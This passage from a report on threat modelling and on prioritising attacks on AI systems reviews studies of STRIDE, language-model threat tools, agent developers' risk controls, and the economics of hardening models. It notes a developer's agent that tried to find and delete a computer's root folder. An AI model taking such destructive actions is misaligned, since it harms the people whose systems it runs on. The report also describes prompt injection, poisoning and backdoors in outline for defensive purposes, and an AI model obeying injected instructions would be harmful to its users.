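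However, recall weights all threats equally. A team could miss 39 minor threats and still catch the one that would ruin the business. The two researchers who marked the reports also counted a threat as correct only if it matched the catalogue, so a team could have lost marks for an original idea.

The third-year teams wrote security requirements both before and after their STRIDE analysis, which hints at its effect on design. Before the analysis, they assumed that the system would check users' identities. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, encrypted transmission of login details and sessions that time out. People often improve on their first attempt whatever method they use, so STRIDE may not explain all of the improvement.

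Professionals may also find more of the important threats if they first decide which assets matter most. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) gave two teams of automotive experts six hours to analyse an app that updates a vehicle's software from a phone. One team used ordinary STRIDE, listing threats and then ranking them. The other ranked the assets first and looked only for threats to the most important ones. The team that ranked assets first found twice as many high-priority threats, while the ordinary STRIDE team found more medium and low ones and finished early. However, only one team used each method, so the difference could easily come from the people, and the team that ranked assets first had an extra member.

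### Threat models drafted by language models

A language model can produce a list of threats in minutes, so it might make threat modelling practical for organisations that have no experts. The main questions are how many threats it misses and whether anyone can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) compared two threat modelling tools on two practice applications that contain deliberate flaws. The researchers gave diagrams and descriptions of the applications to ThreMoLIA, which they had built on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's older tool, which applies STRIDE without a language model. An expert then checked how many of the 70 known flaws were covered by the threats each tool listed. ThreMoLIA's best configuration covered 65 and Microsoft's tool covered 39. One of the applications,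 a mock bank, had ten flaws in its AI customer support. ThreMoLIA covered all ten and Microsoft's tool covered none, which suggests that an organisation with AI customer support shouldn't rely on a tool with no AI threats in its library.

The comparison favours ThreMoLIA in some ways. Listing irrelevant threats doesn't lower a tool's score, so a longer list can only help. Adamov and colleagues reply that a threat isn't wrong just because a particular application lacks the matching flaw. That is reasonable, but someone still has to read the whole list. The applications may also have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers renamed them to reduce this risk.

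Language models have looked worse in comparisons with people. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of human novices and experts. The tools did poorly overall, particularly at finding the threats that experts had found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* describes a test of three models on 24 systems with 745 known threats. The models worked quickly and suggested some plausible threats that weren't in the reference data, but lacked the depth and reliability of experts. Newer models have since overtaken those three, so today's tools may well do better.

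*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested language models on a narrower task, sorting threats to 5G phone networks into STRIDE categories, and still found problems. Larger models usually did better, but not consistently or by enough to make them reliable. Sorting threats correctly matters less than finding them, since a team can act on a threat with the wrong label, as Hernan and colleagues point out.

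Even a correct suggestion can be useless. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues propose that a good description should identify the design flaw and a remedy, explain why the threat matters, and fit the system at hand. One tool they show listed "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" as a threat, although it is a control. For the shop, "a courier note that contains instructions can make the assistant send out other customers' records" would tell the developer where to look, while "an attacker may inject prompts" would be too generic.

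Some tools try to filter out threats that don't apply. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system that reads a project's code, drafts attack trees and rejects any that refer to components the project doesn't have. A human expert then marks false positives. But the evaluation's results were scored by a panel of language models, which may miss the same things as the model that wrote the trees.

Shostack is sceptical that chatbots will soon produce decent threat models. He concedes in Shostack + Friends' *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service* that they might still improve on untrained people or on no threat modelling at all. His main worry is that language models sound confident and write tediously, so readers get bored and accept what they should question. Judging the output takes some of the same skill as doing the analysis. (Shostack sits on the advisory board of a company that sells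 threat modelling tools.)

The shop has no experts, so a draft from a language model is probably better than nothing. Its staff could make the draft easier to judge by asking the model to list the arrows on the diagram that each attack would follow. They know their system well enough to spot an arrow that doesn't exist, even if they know little about security.

### How developers of AI agents handle risk

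Developers who build AI agents have fewer established practices to draw on. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 of these developers at IBM, all from different product teams. Most ranked risks to their own product, and each drew a "bow-tie" diagram of a risk their team had tried to reduce. The diagram shows the risk in the middle, its causes and the controls that prevent them on one side, and its consequences and the controls that limit them on the other.

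The interviews show how developers answer the questions used in threat modelling when they have little guidance, though they didn't test threat modelling itself. Nineteen developers mentioned inaccurate output, which gets worse when an agent builds on its own mistakes over many steps. Sixteen mentioned actions that nobody can explain or trace, 14 mentioned leaks of confidential or personal information, and 10 mentioned harm to the tools and data connected to the agent. One developer's agent had attracted the cybersecurity team's attention by trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything on a computer.

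The developers ranked risks mostly by their effect on the product. They gave priority to risks that would spoil the agent's work, put off users, cause failures after release or break the law. They paid less attention to wider effects, such as lost jobs. Business considerations could affect even the ranking of personal data leaks, which one developer ranked highly because clients always worried about them. MATRA also starts from harms to the business, so a team that uses it could likewise overlook harms to other people unless it deliberately adds them.

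To reduce the risks, developers often limited the agent's freedom. Fifteen fixed some of its actions or responses in advance, eight restricted its tools or how it could use them, seven required a person to approve or revise its actions, and five gave it easier tasks. One team replaced most of the agent's freedom to plan with a predefined workflow. These measures make the agent less useful to customers, who want it to handle tasks that nobody has planned in detail. One developer said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent is.

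The developers had few dependable alternatives. Many controls that leave an agent free to act use a second language model to check its work, and 17 developers worried that these controls were themselves inconsistent. Instructions in the agent's prompt were also unreliable, because the agent could ignore them. Thirteen developers complained that mature controls didn't exist yet, and ten said they had trouble assessing the risks.

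Some teams gave up less functionality. One made sure people could undo anything its agent did. Another noticed that its agent might send confidential sales data to Google Search, so it let the agent use the sales database and the search tool separately but not together. An attack tree can help a team find narrow restrictions like this.

Lee and colleagues warn against generalising from their sample. All the developers worked at one company and had experience addressing the risks of agents, so developers elsewhere may be less aware of them. The numbers also count only how many developers brought up a subject, not how common the problem is.

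A small survey offers weak evidence that awareness of attacks on machine learning depends on training in security. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, asked 12 professionals about their backgrounds and their concern about such attacks. Both measures of a security background were statistically linked to concern ($p = 0.017$ and $0.035$), whereas neither measure of a machine-learning background was ($p = 0.056$ and $0.101$). However, a strict correction for running six such tests would require a $p$-value below about 0.008, which none of these four meets. Kakkad and colleagues also cite a larger study, with interviews at 28 organisations, in which most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems.

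The researchers also built two exercises for students at Carnegie Mellon University. In one, students had to poison a chatbot that learns from its conversations. The exercises got students interested in such attacks, but this does not show whether the students will later build safer systems.

### Which outcomes researchers have measured

The evidence gets thinner as one moves from lists of threats towards actual harm, and it is thinner for AI than for ordinary software.

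| Outcome | Ordinary software and networks | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Threats found | Measured for students, a few professionals and language models | Measured for ten known flaws in one practice application, and illustrated in case studies by the designers of methods |
| Defences adopted | Measured in one organisation | Reported by developers at one company, who weren't testing threat modelling |
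| Attacks blocked | Measured in one organisation, without a comparison group | Not measured |
| Breaches avoided | Not measured | Not measured |

Breaches are hard to study because they are fairly rare. Suppose 10% of organisations have a serious breach each year and threat modelling halves that to 5%. A trial would need about 430 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The approximate number per group is

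$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

with $p_1=0.10$ and $p_2=0.05$. If the true effect were a fall from 10% to 8%, each group would need about 3,200. Insurance data made a rough comparison possible for Cyber Essentials because insurers could tell who held a certificate. Threat modelling has no equivalent certificate, and two companies that both say they do it may mean very different things.

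Until someone runs a large trial, the case for threat modelling AI systems rests on the New York results, tests with known flaws, and reasoning about mechanisms. Reasoning about mechanisms is stronger evidence than it may sound. For example, the team with the sales database didn't need a trial to know that blocking the transfer of confidential data to a search engine would prevent that particular leak.

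### Practical objections

Threat modelling takes time from people who are in short supply. The shop's corrected diagram has 13 parts. Diagrams in the first two years of the student study averaged 14, and an exhaustive analysis of one would have produced about 214 threats. At 1.8 threats an hour, one person would need about 15 working days to find them all, and the shop has only 20 days for security. But hardly anyone needs to be exhaustive. The students saved time by treating similar parts of the diagram as one, and concentrating on the most important assets saves more. In New York, people with more education or experience had no significant advantage, and an administrative employee noticed that a shared drive was open to far too many people. A novice can evidently find serious problems in a system they know, though they may need an expert's help to design the fix.

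Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, point out that threat analysis has no agreed definition of when it is finished, so people have to validate the threats they find, which also slows the work. Language models could make this worse by producing more threats than anyone can check. A team can limit the problem by setting a time limit and starting with the most serious harms.

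Results also vary widely between analysts. The best student team found 53 correct threats and the worst found 8. Combining several analyses helps, but they can miss the same flaws. When Adamov's team ran ThreMoLIA on the mock bank with different amounts of documentation, one configuration missed 9 of the 63 flaws and another missed 11. If the misses had been independent, the combined list would have missed one or two ($9 \times 11 / 63 \approx 1.6$). It missed five, because some flaws were hard to find both times. People with different jobs may complement each other better. In New York, technicians mostly chose a technology as the asset everything depended on, while support staff more often chose relationships, funding or policies.

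A threat model can be out of date within weeks. Tuma and colleagues note that some teams release software every few days, and that design changes can mean repeating the whole analysis. With AI products, a supplier may also replace the underlying model. Nine of the IBM developers said they put off safeguards under time pressure, especially when products or models changed faster than they could evaluate new protections. A team can reduce the work by repeating only the part of the analysis that a change affects. For example, if the shop gives its assistant a tool for issuing refunds, it should recheck every route by which a stranger's text could trigger a refund, but it doesn't need to redo its analysis of the website's login page. Replacing the model is less of a problem for threats that the shop has dealt with outside the model, such as through database permissions.

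Finally, a team may list a threat but never address it. In New York, two senior leaders judged that nearly all the plans would address the right threats, but that 9 of the 25 were too vague to implement. One of the nine included the words "Better change control." Still, 21 participants reported after 30 days that they had put at least one of their defences in place. It probably helped that some of them used a wall of their main meeting room as a board of urgent priorities, which they worked through in two-week periods.

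Such a board works best when the people around it control the systems that need fixing. Fifteen of the IBM developers described risks in components that belonged to other teams or that they considered outside their responsibility. One had found a vulnerability in a tool that another team maintained. That team didn't consider it a priority, so the developer's team had to look for a workaround.

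## Why put the most probable threats first?

A threat model usually lists more threats than a team has time to address. Many security engineers would start with the most probable ones, and the argument for doing so has four steps.

1. An organisation runs out of time and money before it runs out of threats.
2. Attackers have limited time and money too, so most of them take the cheapest route to what they want.
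3. Threats therefore differ greatly in likelihood.
4. A day spent on a likely threat prevents more harm on average than a day spent on an unlikely one, so a team that gives every threat equal effort wastes much of it.

Hardly anyone disputes that budgets are limited. The claim that attackers prefer easy routes fits criminals who want money better than it fits spies or vandals, and it doesn't apply to accidents at all. The case for putting the most probable threats first also depends on an unstated assumption that the threats would do similar harm and take similar effort to prevent. When that assumption is false, a team that ranks threats by probability alone can make serious mistakes.

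### Making attacks cost more than they pay

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle of *work factor*, which Evtimov and colleagues later applied to machine learning. Perfect security is usually impossible, so the defender tries to make an attack take more effort than it is worth to the attacker. The best measures require much more effort from the attacker than from the defender, who should need little.

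One such measure is a lockout, in which a system stops responding after several bad inputs. Evtimov's team, who suggest this measure, found that attacks on the systems they studied seldom worked at the first attempt, even when the attacker knew every component and all the model's parameters. For example, an online marketplace might use a model to screen new listings for fraud. Suppose a fraudulent listing gets through 5% of the time, costs 10 cents to post and earns $50 if it succeeds. If each attempt is independent, the fraudster needs 20 attempts on average and spends $2. If the marketplace closes an account after three rejected listings, and a new account costs $10 to set up, each account succeeds with a probability of $1-0.95^3$, or about 14%. The fraudster then needs seven accounts on average and spends about $72, which is more than the fraud earns.

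Designers can also choose inputs that are harder to fake. If a service accepts image files, an attacker can upload a different picture. To fool a car's camera, the attacker has to project a false object onto the road or build a physical one, which takes equipment or detailed knowledge of the model. Objects that fool a depth sensor are even harder to make and more conspicuous. Video also helps. Evtimov and colleagues saw physical objects fool a model in some frames but not others, so a system could treat predictions that change between frames as a sign of attack.

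Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* notes that Saltzer and Schroeder themselves thought work factor applied only imperfectly to computers. An attacker can't defeat some controls just by putting in more effort. The shop's database will refuse the thousandth request for Ben's record just as it did the first, unless the attacker finds a bug, and nobody can say in advance how long that would take. The effort an attack requires can also fall sharply when somebody publishes a tool that automates it.

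### Counting costs on both sides

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, argue that every threat model must assess costs for both the attacker and the defender. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Compare what the attacker would gain with what the attack would cost. An attack with a high benefit and a low cost is very likely, and one with a low benefit and a high cost is unlikely.
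2. Simulate the attack to estimate the damage, and combine the damage with the likelihood to get the risk.
3. Compare the risk with the cost of a countermeasure, including the work of building it, the computing power it uses and its upkeep.

Earlier advice was to build a countermeasure if an attack would have a relevant impact. Apruzzese and colleagues object that this can waste money when the attack is unlikely. In slides presented in 2023, they shorten their position to the rule that a real defender will prioritise the most likely threats. Their full procedure is better than this rule because it also considers damage and the cost of defence.

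Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, questioned whether to put inputs that attackers optimise to fool a model first. Many attacks that were more common already got past detection, so he asked, "why prioritize this one?" Berlin also thought that most of a criminal's expense lay not in the optimisation but in engineering a tool that produces many different attacks without an obvious common mark.

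Researchers often measure an attacker's effort by counting queries to the model, but this leaves out human work. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a contest in which entrants disguised phishing pages to evade detectors. The winning team of two used 320 queries and finished on the last of 42 days, while the third-place entrant, working alone, used 608 and finished on day 12. The winners spent part of that time waiting to see how others did, so the dates exaggerate the difference in effort, but a criminal would probably still prefer the third-place method.

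The attacker's gain and the defender's loss also need separate estimates. A thief might sell the shop's 8,000 customer records for $1,000, even though the leak would cost the shop $400,000. The $1,000 affects the likelihood of the attack, because the thief weighs it against the cost of attacking, while the $400,000 is the impact. If the shop judged the thief's motive by its own loss, it would expect attackers to be far more determined than they are likely to be.

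Estimating likelihood from costs is circular, since an attack may be rare only because an existing control makes it expensive. A team that removes the control because it sees few attacks may soon see more. Before dropping any control, the team should therefore estimate what the attack would cost without it.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers whether defences are worth their overhead in models that watch network traffic for intruders. Researchers often attack such models with gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the model's output. Real attackers can't see a deployed model's gradients, and outsiders usually can't query the model. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change one freely. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks in this field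 add a lot of overhead for little benefit.

That conclusion covers one method of evasion, and attackers have others. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) raises the possibility that an attacker could try random changes to a file and keep the ones that work best, without computing gradients. A team that has ruled out the more sophisticated method should still estimate how much effort this simpler one would take.

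### An 80-day budget

A made-up example shows how much the order of work can matter. A company has 80 staff-days to spend on five threats. For each threat, the table lists the chance that it succeeds in a year, the loss if it does, the days needed for a control, and the share of the risk that the control removes.

| Threat | Yearly probability | Loss | Expected loss a year | Days needed | Share of risk removed | Expected loss removed | Removed per day |
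|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | $500,000 | $100,000 | 20 | 80% | $80,000 | $4,000 |
| B | 10% | $1m | $100,000 | 40 | 70% | $70,000 | $1,750 |
| C | 5% | $1m | $50,000 | 20 | 50% | $25,000 | $1,250 |
| D | 2% | $200,000 | $4,000 | 30 | 50% | $2,000 | $67 |
| E | 0.1% | $100,000 | $100 | 60 | 60% | $60 | $1 |

If the company works in order of probability, it finishes A, B and C in exactly 80 days and removes $175,000 of expected loss a year. If it gives each threat 16 days instead, and the benefit is proportional to the effort, it removes only about $113,000:

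$$\tfrac{16}{20}\times 80{,}000+\tfrac{16}{40}\times 70{,}000+\tfrac{16}{20}\times 25{,}000+\tfrac{16}{30}\times 2{,}000+\tfrac{16}{60}\times 60\approx 113{,}000$$

The size of the gap depends on how much benefit partial work brings. Many controls do nothing until they are finished. If that were true of every control here, equal shares would remove nothing, because each control needs more than 16 days. In other cases, the first days of work achieve the most. If a fraction $x$ of the work on a threat brings $1-(1-x)^2$ of the benefit, so that half the work brings three quarters of it, equal shares remove about $147,000. That is still less than $175,000, but the penalty for spreading effort is less than half as large.

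In this example, probability happens to give the right order. It would not if the company also faced threat F, which has a 0.1% chance of causing a $200m loss, and a control that would take 40 days and halve the risk. F is as improbable as E, so a company that ranks by probability would still do A, B and C and remove $175,000 of expected loss. But F has an expected loss of $200,000 a year, and the control removes $100,000 of it, or $2,500 per day of work. The company would remove more by completing A and F and spending the remaining 20 days on half of B, for a total of $80,000 + $100,000 + $35,000 = $215,000.

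The right measure is therefore the expected loss that each day of work removes. Expected loss alone ranks A and B equally, although A takes half as long to deal with and its control removes more of that loss. A company that chose F and B would use up its 80 days and remove only $170,000 of expected loss.

If half a control for B is worthless, the company should do A, F and C, which also takes 80 days and removes $205,000. When controls can't be divided, the best plan depends on which ones fit the budget together, so a team should compare a few combinations instead of just working down the ranking. One uncertain number can also change the ranking. If the true probability of F were 0.01%, its control would remove only $250 per day and F would drop below C.

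Ranking threats by probability is still a reasonable way to start when a team knows little about losses or costs. It gives good results if the losses fall in a fairly narrow range, as they do for A to E, where the largest is ten times the smallest. But the loss from F is 2,000 times the loss from E, and a ranking by probability can't reflect that.

### When does it pay to harden a model?

Engineers can harden a model against evasion, for instance by training it on inputs that an attack has altered. The resulting "robust" model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, because hardening discards weak correlations that help with prediction but that an attacker can exploit. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) works out how much accuracy a company should be willing to give up for robustness.

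Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model and $A-z$ the accuracy of the hardened one. A share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c$, and an error caused by an attack costs $k$ times as much. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. In their text they also assume that every attack on the hardened model fails, but in their equation the hardened model gets attacks wrong as often as it gets anything else wrong. Using the equation, the two models have the same average cost per prediction when

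$$c(1-p)(1-A)+kcp=c(1-p)(1-A+z)+kcp(1-A+z)$$

Dividing by $c$ and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives

$$kp(A-z)=(1-p)z$$

The left side is the benefit of stopping attacks, and the right side is the cost of the extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. Solving for $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy that the company should tolerate:

$$z=\frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}$$

For a model with 95% accuracy, the results are as follows.

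| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack error, relative to an ordinary one | Tolerable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.95 percentage points |
| 1% | 100 | 47.7 points |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.0095 points |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.94 points |

If attacks make up 1% of inputs and cost no more than ordinary errors, the hardened model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. The required accuracy is nearly the same if attacks are a hundred times rarer and a hundred times more expensive. As with threats E and F, a company can't decide from the frequency of attacks alone.

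A tolerable loss of about 48 points means that attacks are doing so much damage that almost any remedy beats doing nothing. It doesn't justify deploying a model that is wrong more than half the time, and there may be a better remedy than hardening. A bank, for example, might have a person check every large payment.

Raff and colleagues write that hardening helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate. Their equation implies the opposite, since the tolerable loss rises with that model's accuracy, $A$. This is because it equates a model's ordinary accuracy with its resistance to attack after hardening, which is a strong simplification.

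A more flexible version has separate success rates for attacks. If a share $r$ of attacks succeed against the ordinary model and a share $s$ against the hardened one, the tolerable loss is

$$z=\frac{kp(r-s)}{1-p}$$

Raff and colleagues cite research in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time. Suppose hardening cuts that rate to 10% and attacks make up 1% of inputs. The tolerable loss of accuracy is then about 0.23 percentage points if a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, and about 23 points if it does 100 times as much. Assuming that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds therefore makes hardening look considerably better than it may be.

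To estimate $p$, Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of predictions. If a company checks 3,000 and finds no attacks, it can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of inputs, provided its staff would recognise one. When attacks cost 100 times as much as ordinary errors, the tolerable loss under the original equation could still be as high as 8.6 points. A sample of 30,000 without an attack would lower that limit to about 0.9 points.

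### Adding the cost of training

Hardening also makes training more expensive. Let $D$ be the extra training cost divided by the number of predictions the model makes before the company retrains it. The division matters because every other term in the equation is a cost per prediction. Adding $D$ to the cost of the hardened model and solving for $c$ gives

$$c=\frac{D}{kpA-z(1-p+kp)}$$

Hardening is worthwhile only if an ordinary error costs more than this. If the denominator is zero or negative, hardening is never worthwhile, because the hardened model loses too much accuracy even if the extra training is free. When attacks and ordinary errors cost the same, the formula reduces to $c=D/(pA-z)$, the result Raff and colleagues give. Their preceding equation subtracts the cost of attacks on the hardened model, apparently a misprint, since their result follows only if that cost is added.

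Raff and colleagues put the computing cost of hardening at 100 to over 1,000 times that of ordinary training. Take a model that costs $5,000 to train normally and 100 times as much to harden, so the extra cost is $495,000. Attacks are 1% of inputs and cost the same as ordinary errors, and hardening lowers accuracy from 95% to 94.5%. If the model makes 100 million predictions before retraining, $D$ is about half a cent, and hardening pays when an error costs more than

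$$\frac{0.00495}{0.01\times 0.95-0.005}=\$1.10$$

With only a million predictions, an error would have to cost more than $110 to justify hardening the model. Hardening may therefore be worthwhile for a large platform but not for a small firm with the same rate of attacks.

How much more hardening costs than ordinary training matters as much as the number of predictions. If it cost ten times as much instead of 100, the thresholds would fall to 10 cents and $10. Researchers have proposed cheaper training methods, but Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether a defence that uses little computing power is also cheap to deploy. Engineers' time could easily cost more than the computers.

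### Four classes of attack

Raff and colleagues use their model to sort attacks by whether hardening is worthwhile. They consider three levels of knowledge. An attacker may only be able to send inputs and see the answers, may know some details of the system, or may know everything about it, including the training data. They then place each combination in one of four classes:

- *Realistic* attacks have a reasonable chance of success and a measurable effect, so a hardened model would be an important defence.
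- *Solvable* attacks could happen, but other available techniques work well against them.
- *Unrealistic* attacks are unlikely unless the defender is negligent.
- *Impractical* attacks require so much information that they would cost the attacker an unreasonable amount.

| Attack | Attacker sees only answers | Attacker knows some details | Attacker knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |
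| Model extraction and leaks of training data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |

These ratings come from judgement, not measurement. In the published version of the paper, Raff and colleagues add that the ratings apply to an average company, and that an attack they call impractical may be a real concern for a particular company.

Attacks that require complete knowledge of a model can be called impractical because an attacker with that knowledge usually has easier options. Someone who can secretly alter a patient's scan to fool a diagnostic model could more easily alter the medical record. This reasoning fails when complete knowledge is easy to get. Cylance sold an antivirus program that combined machine learning with a list of approved software to prevent false alarms. Researchers took the program apart, copied text associated with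 the approved software into malicious files, and got the files past the detector. Anyone who bought the program could have done this. Raff and colleagues count it as an attack with complete knowledge and consider hardening one of the few workable remedies. The same problem arises with any model whose weights are public.

The label "solvable" rests largely on differential privacy, a technique that adds carefully chosen randomness so that a model's answers reveal little about any single training record. It protects personal data well but makes the model somewhat less accurate, and it only slows down copying of the model. Raff and colleagues argue that copying seldom makes sense anyway, because the copy is at best as good as the original. In their example, researchers copied a translation model for one pair of languages, whereas a service with over 100 languages has about 5,000 pairs. This argument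 is weaker for large language models, because a rival can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a common technique called distillation, and make money from the result without overtaking the original.

The rating of poisoning as "unrealistic" depends on what counts as poisoning. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, to produce racist tweets. Raff and colleagues left Tay out of their case studies because the users did this by hand, without an attack algorithm. That distinction hardly matters to a company deciding what to defend. A shop that retrains its assistant on strangers' emails is in much the same position as Tay's developers. Raff and colleagues' remedy for Tay is to have people review the incoming data and each new version of the model before release, which would cost much less than hardening.

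*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* provides a partial check on the ratings by comparing the six most studied attacks on AI with how 271 practitioners use AI at work. The assumptions about attackers in all six applied to real systems, although researchers often assumed that attackers had information they would rarely have in practice. This is a reason not to dismiss a whole type of attack, but it doesn't show that anyone attempts these attacks.

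Even when an attack is realistic, hardening a model against it takes time that could go to other controls. At a government tax office in China, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and sign invoices with a cryptographic key. The key would stop an impostor however convincing the fake face was, unless the impostor also stole it.

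Raff and colleagues still recommend that some organisations assess their models and harden the ones at highest risk. They single out governments and their suppliers, banks and other targets that offer a large reward, and companies whose models other businesses build into their own products. They suggest that other companies include hardening in their long-term plans, since attackers may turn to evasion once ordinary security has closed the easier routes.

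## Which attacks on AI systems are common?

Most attacks researchers have observed on AI systems are simple. Phishers blur a logo, website owners paste in a stock phrase that tells AI models to ignore their instructions, and intruders get in through exposed passwords or a supplier's software without touching a model. But nobody counts all attacks, and each source of evidence misses some kinds almost completely.

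### Tricks in phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues, who want threat models to weigh attackers' costs, looked for evasion attacks in the records of a commercial phishing detector. The detector runs several image models on a screenshot of a web page, for instance to recognise a company's logo or find a login form. It blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. The researchers studied the 40 websites that phishers imitated most in July 2022, for which the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages that month.

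Two of the researchers checked whether someone might have altered each of these pages to evade the detector. They stopped after finding 100 such pages, which took about 4,600 screenshots. The detector had trouble classifying the other 4,500 for reasons unrelated to evasion, such as a new logo that was missing from its training data. Even among these hard-to-classify pages, only about 2% looked like deliberate evasion. The researchers then worked out which tricks the 100 pages used.

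| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Altered company name in the logo | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Most of these tricks require only basic image-editing software, and phishers have for decades blurred and stretched text to defeat text-recognition software.

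Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove that no phisher used gradients, because they can't tell from a page how someone made it. A bigger problem is that analysts received only pages that the detector couldn't classify confidently. If a phisher had used a sophisticated attack to make the detector confidently classify a page as harmless, the analysts would never have seen that page. The study is therefore good evidence that phishers use simple tricks, but weak evidence that they use nothing else.

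The researchers also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" found two, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" found six. Journalists rarely use those terms, so the search probably missed some cases.

### Spam on Facebook

A spammer on Facebook has to get past much more than an image model. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, describe four layers of defence:

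1. *Automation.* Is a program performing the action instead of a person?
2. *Access.* Did the account get its permissions legitimately, or is it fake or stolen?
3. *Activity.* Does the account behave like a normal user, for example in how fast it acts and whom it contacts?
4. *Application.* Does the content itself break the rules, for example on nudity or hate speech?

The models that researchers usually attack are in the fourth layer. Fooling one of them achieves nothing if an earlier layer has already blocked the account. Many evasion attacks also need hundreds of queries in a short time, which is the kind of behaviour the first layer is meant to detect. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post. So a spammer may gain more from a supply of convincing accounts than from an altered picture. According to Apruzzese and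 colleagues, most of the abuse does come from fake or stolen accounts.

Research papers give a different impression of what attackers do. The same team examined 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these papers, 63% used images in their experiments, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where paid criminals work every day. Only 20% of the papers included an experiment on a real machine-learning system.

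The gap between research and practice hasn't closed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, from 2026, still tests its models against an attacker who knows everything about them, though it calls such access "highly unrealistic" in practice. This is a sensible way to test a defence, but it makes the number of papers about an attack a poor measure of how often anyone attempts it.

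### What outsiders can reach

An attack can be common only if attackers have the access it requires. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 about what outsiders could do with the AI systems they worked on.

| What outsiders might do | Possible | Not possible |
|---|---|---|
| Get at the training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
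| Get at the model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Send the model queries | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| See the model's outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

The most common combination of access, reported by 32.8% of practitioners, let outsiders send queries to the system and see the results but nothing else. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access. The rest gave another answer or none.

The survey covered six attacks: poisoning, evasion, model extraction, backdoors, membership inference and attribute inference. A *backdoor* is a hidden pattern that makes a model give the answer an attacker wants, and attackers often plant it through the training data. *Membership inference* means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data, and *attribute inference* means deducing general properties of that data from the model's weights. Each attack was possible against some of the systems. Outsiders had the access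 needed for membership inference in 37.3% of cases, model extraction in 35.3%, and evasion without knowledge of the model in 34.6%. They had the access needed for evasion with full knowledge of the model in only 4.1% of cases, and for planting and triggering a backdoor directly in 4.7%.

The low figures for training data leave out indirect routes of attack. Almost half the practitioners (48.1%) took a model from a third party and trained it further on their own data, so the model could already have contained a backdoor. Some also used data from public sources, which an attacker could alter before the company collected it, as in Microsoft's oil-futures example.

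Researchers had often overestimated how much training data an attacker could change. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, the attacker could change between 10% and 30% of the data, and in the other three even more. Many companies in the survey took no data from public sources. Those that relied heavily on public sources probably used several, and an attacker would rarely control all of them.

Researchers also assumed more queries than many systems allow. Of 11 papers on evasion without knowledge of the model, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries and only two needed fewer. Of 40 papers on model extraction, five needed fewer than 100. The practitioners' systems were more often at one extreme or the other:

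| Queries an outsider may send | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Systems with no query limit are open to attacks however many queries they need, which makes the mismatch less serious than it looks. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against the 24.1% of systems that allow at least that many, while one that needs only a handful might be possible against up to 44.4%. Attacks that need fewer queries would thus have nearly twice as many possible targets, but the query-heavy attacks in the research papers would still have many.

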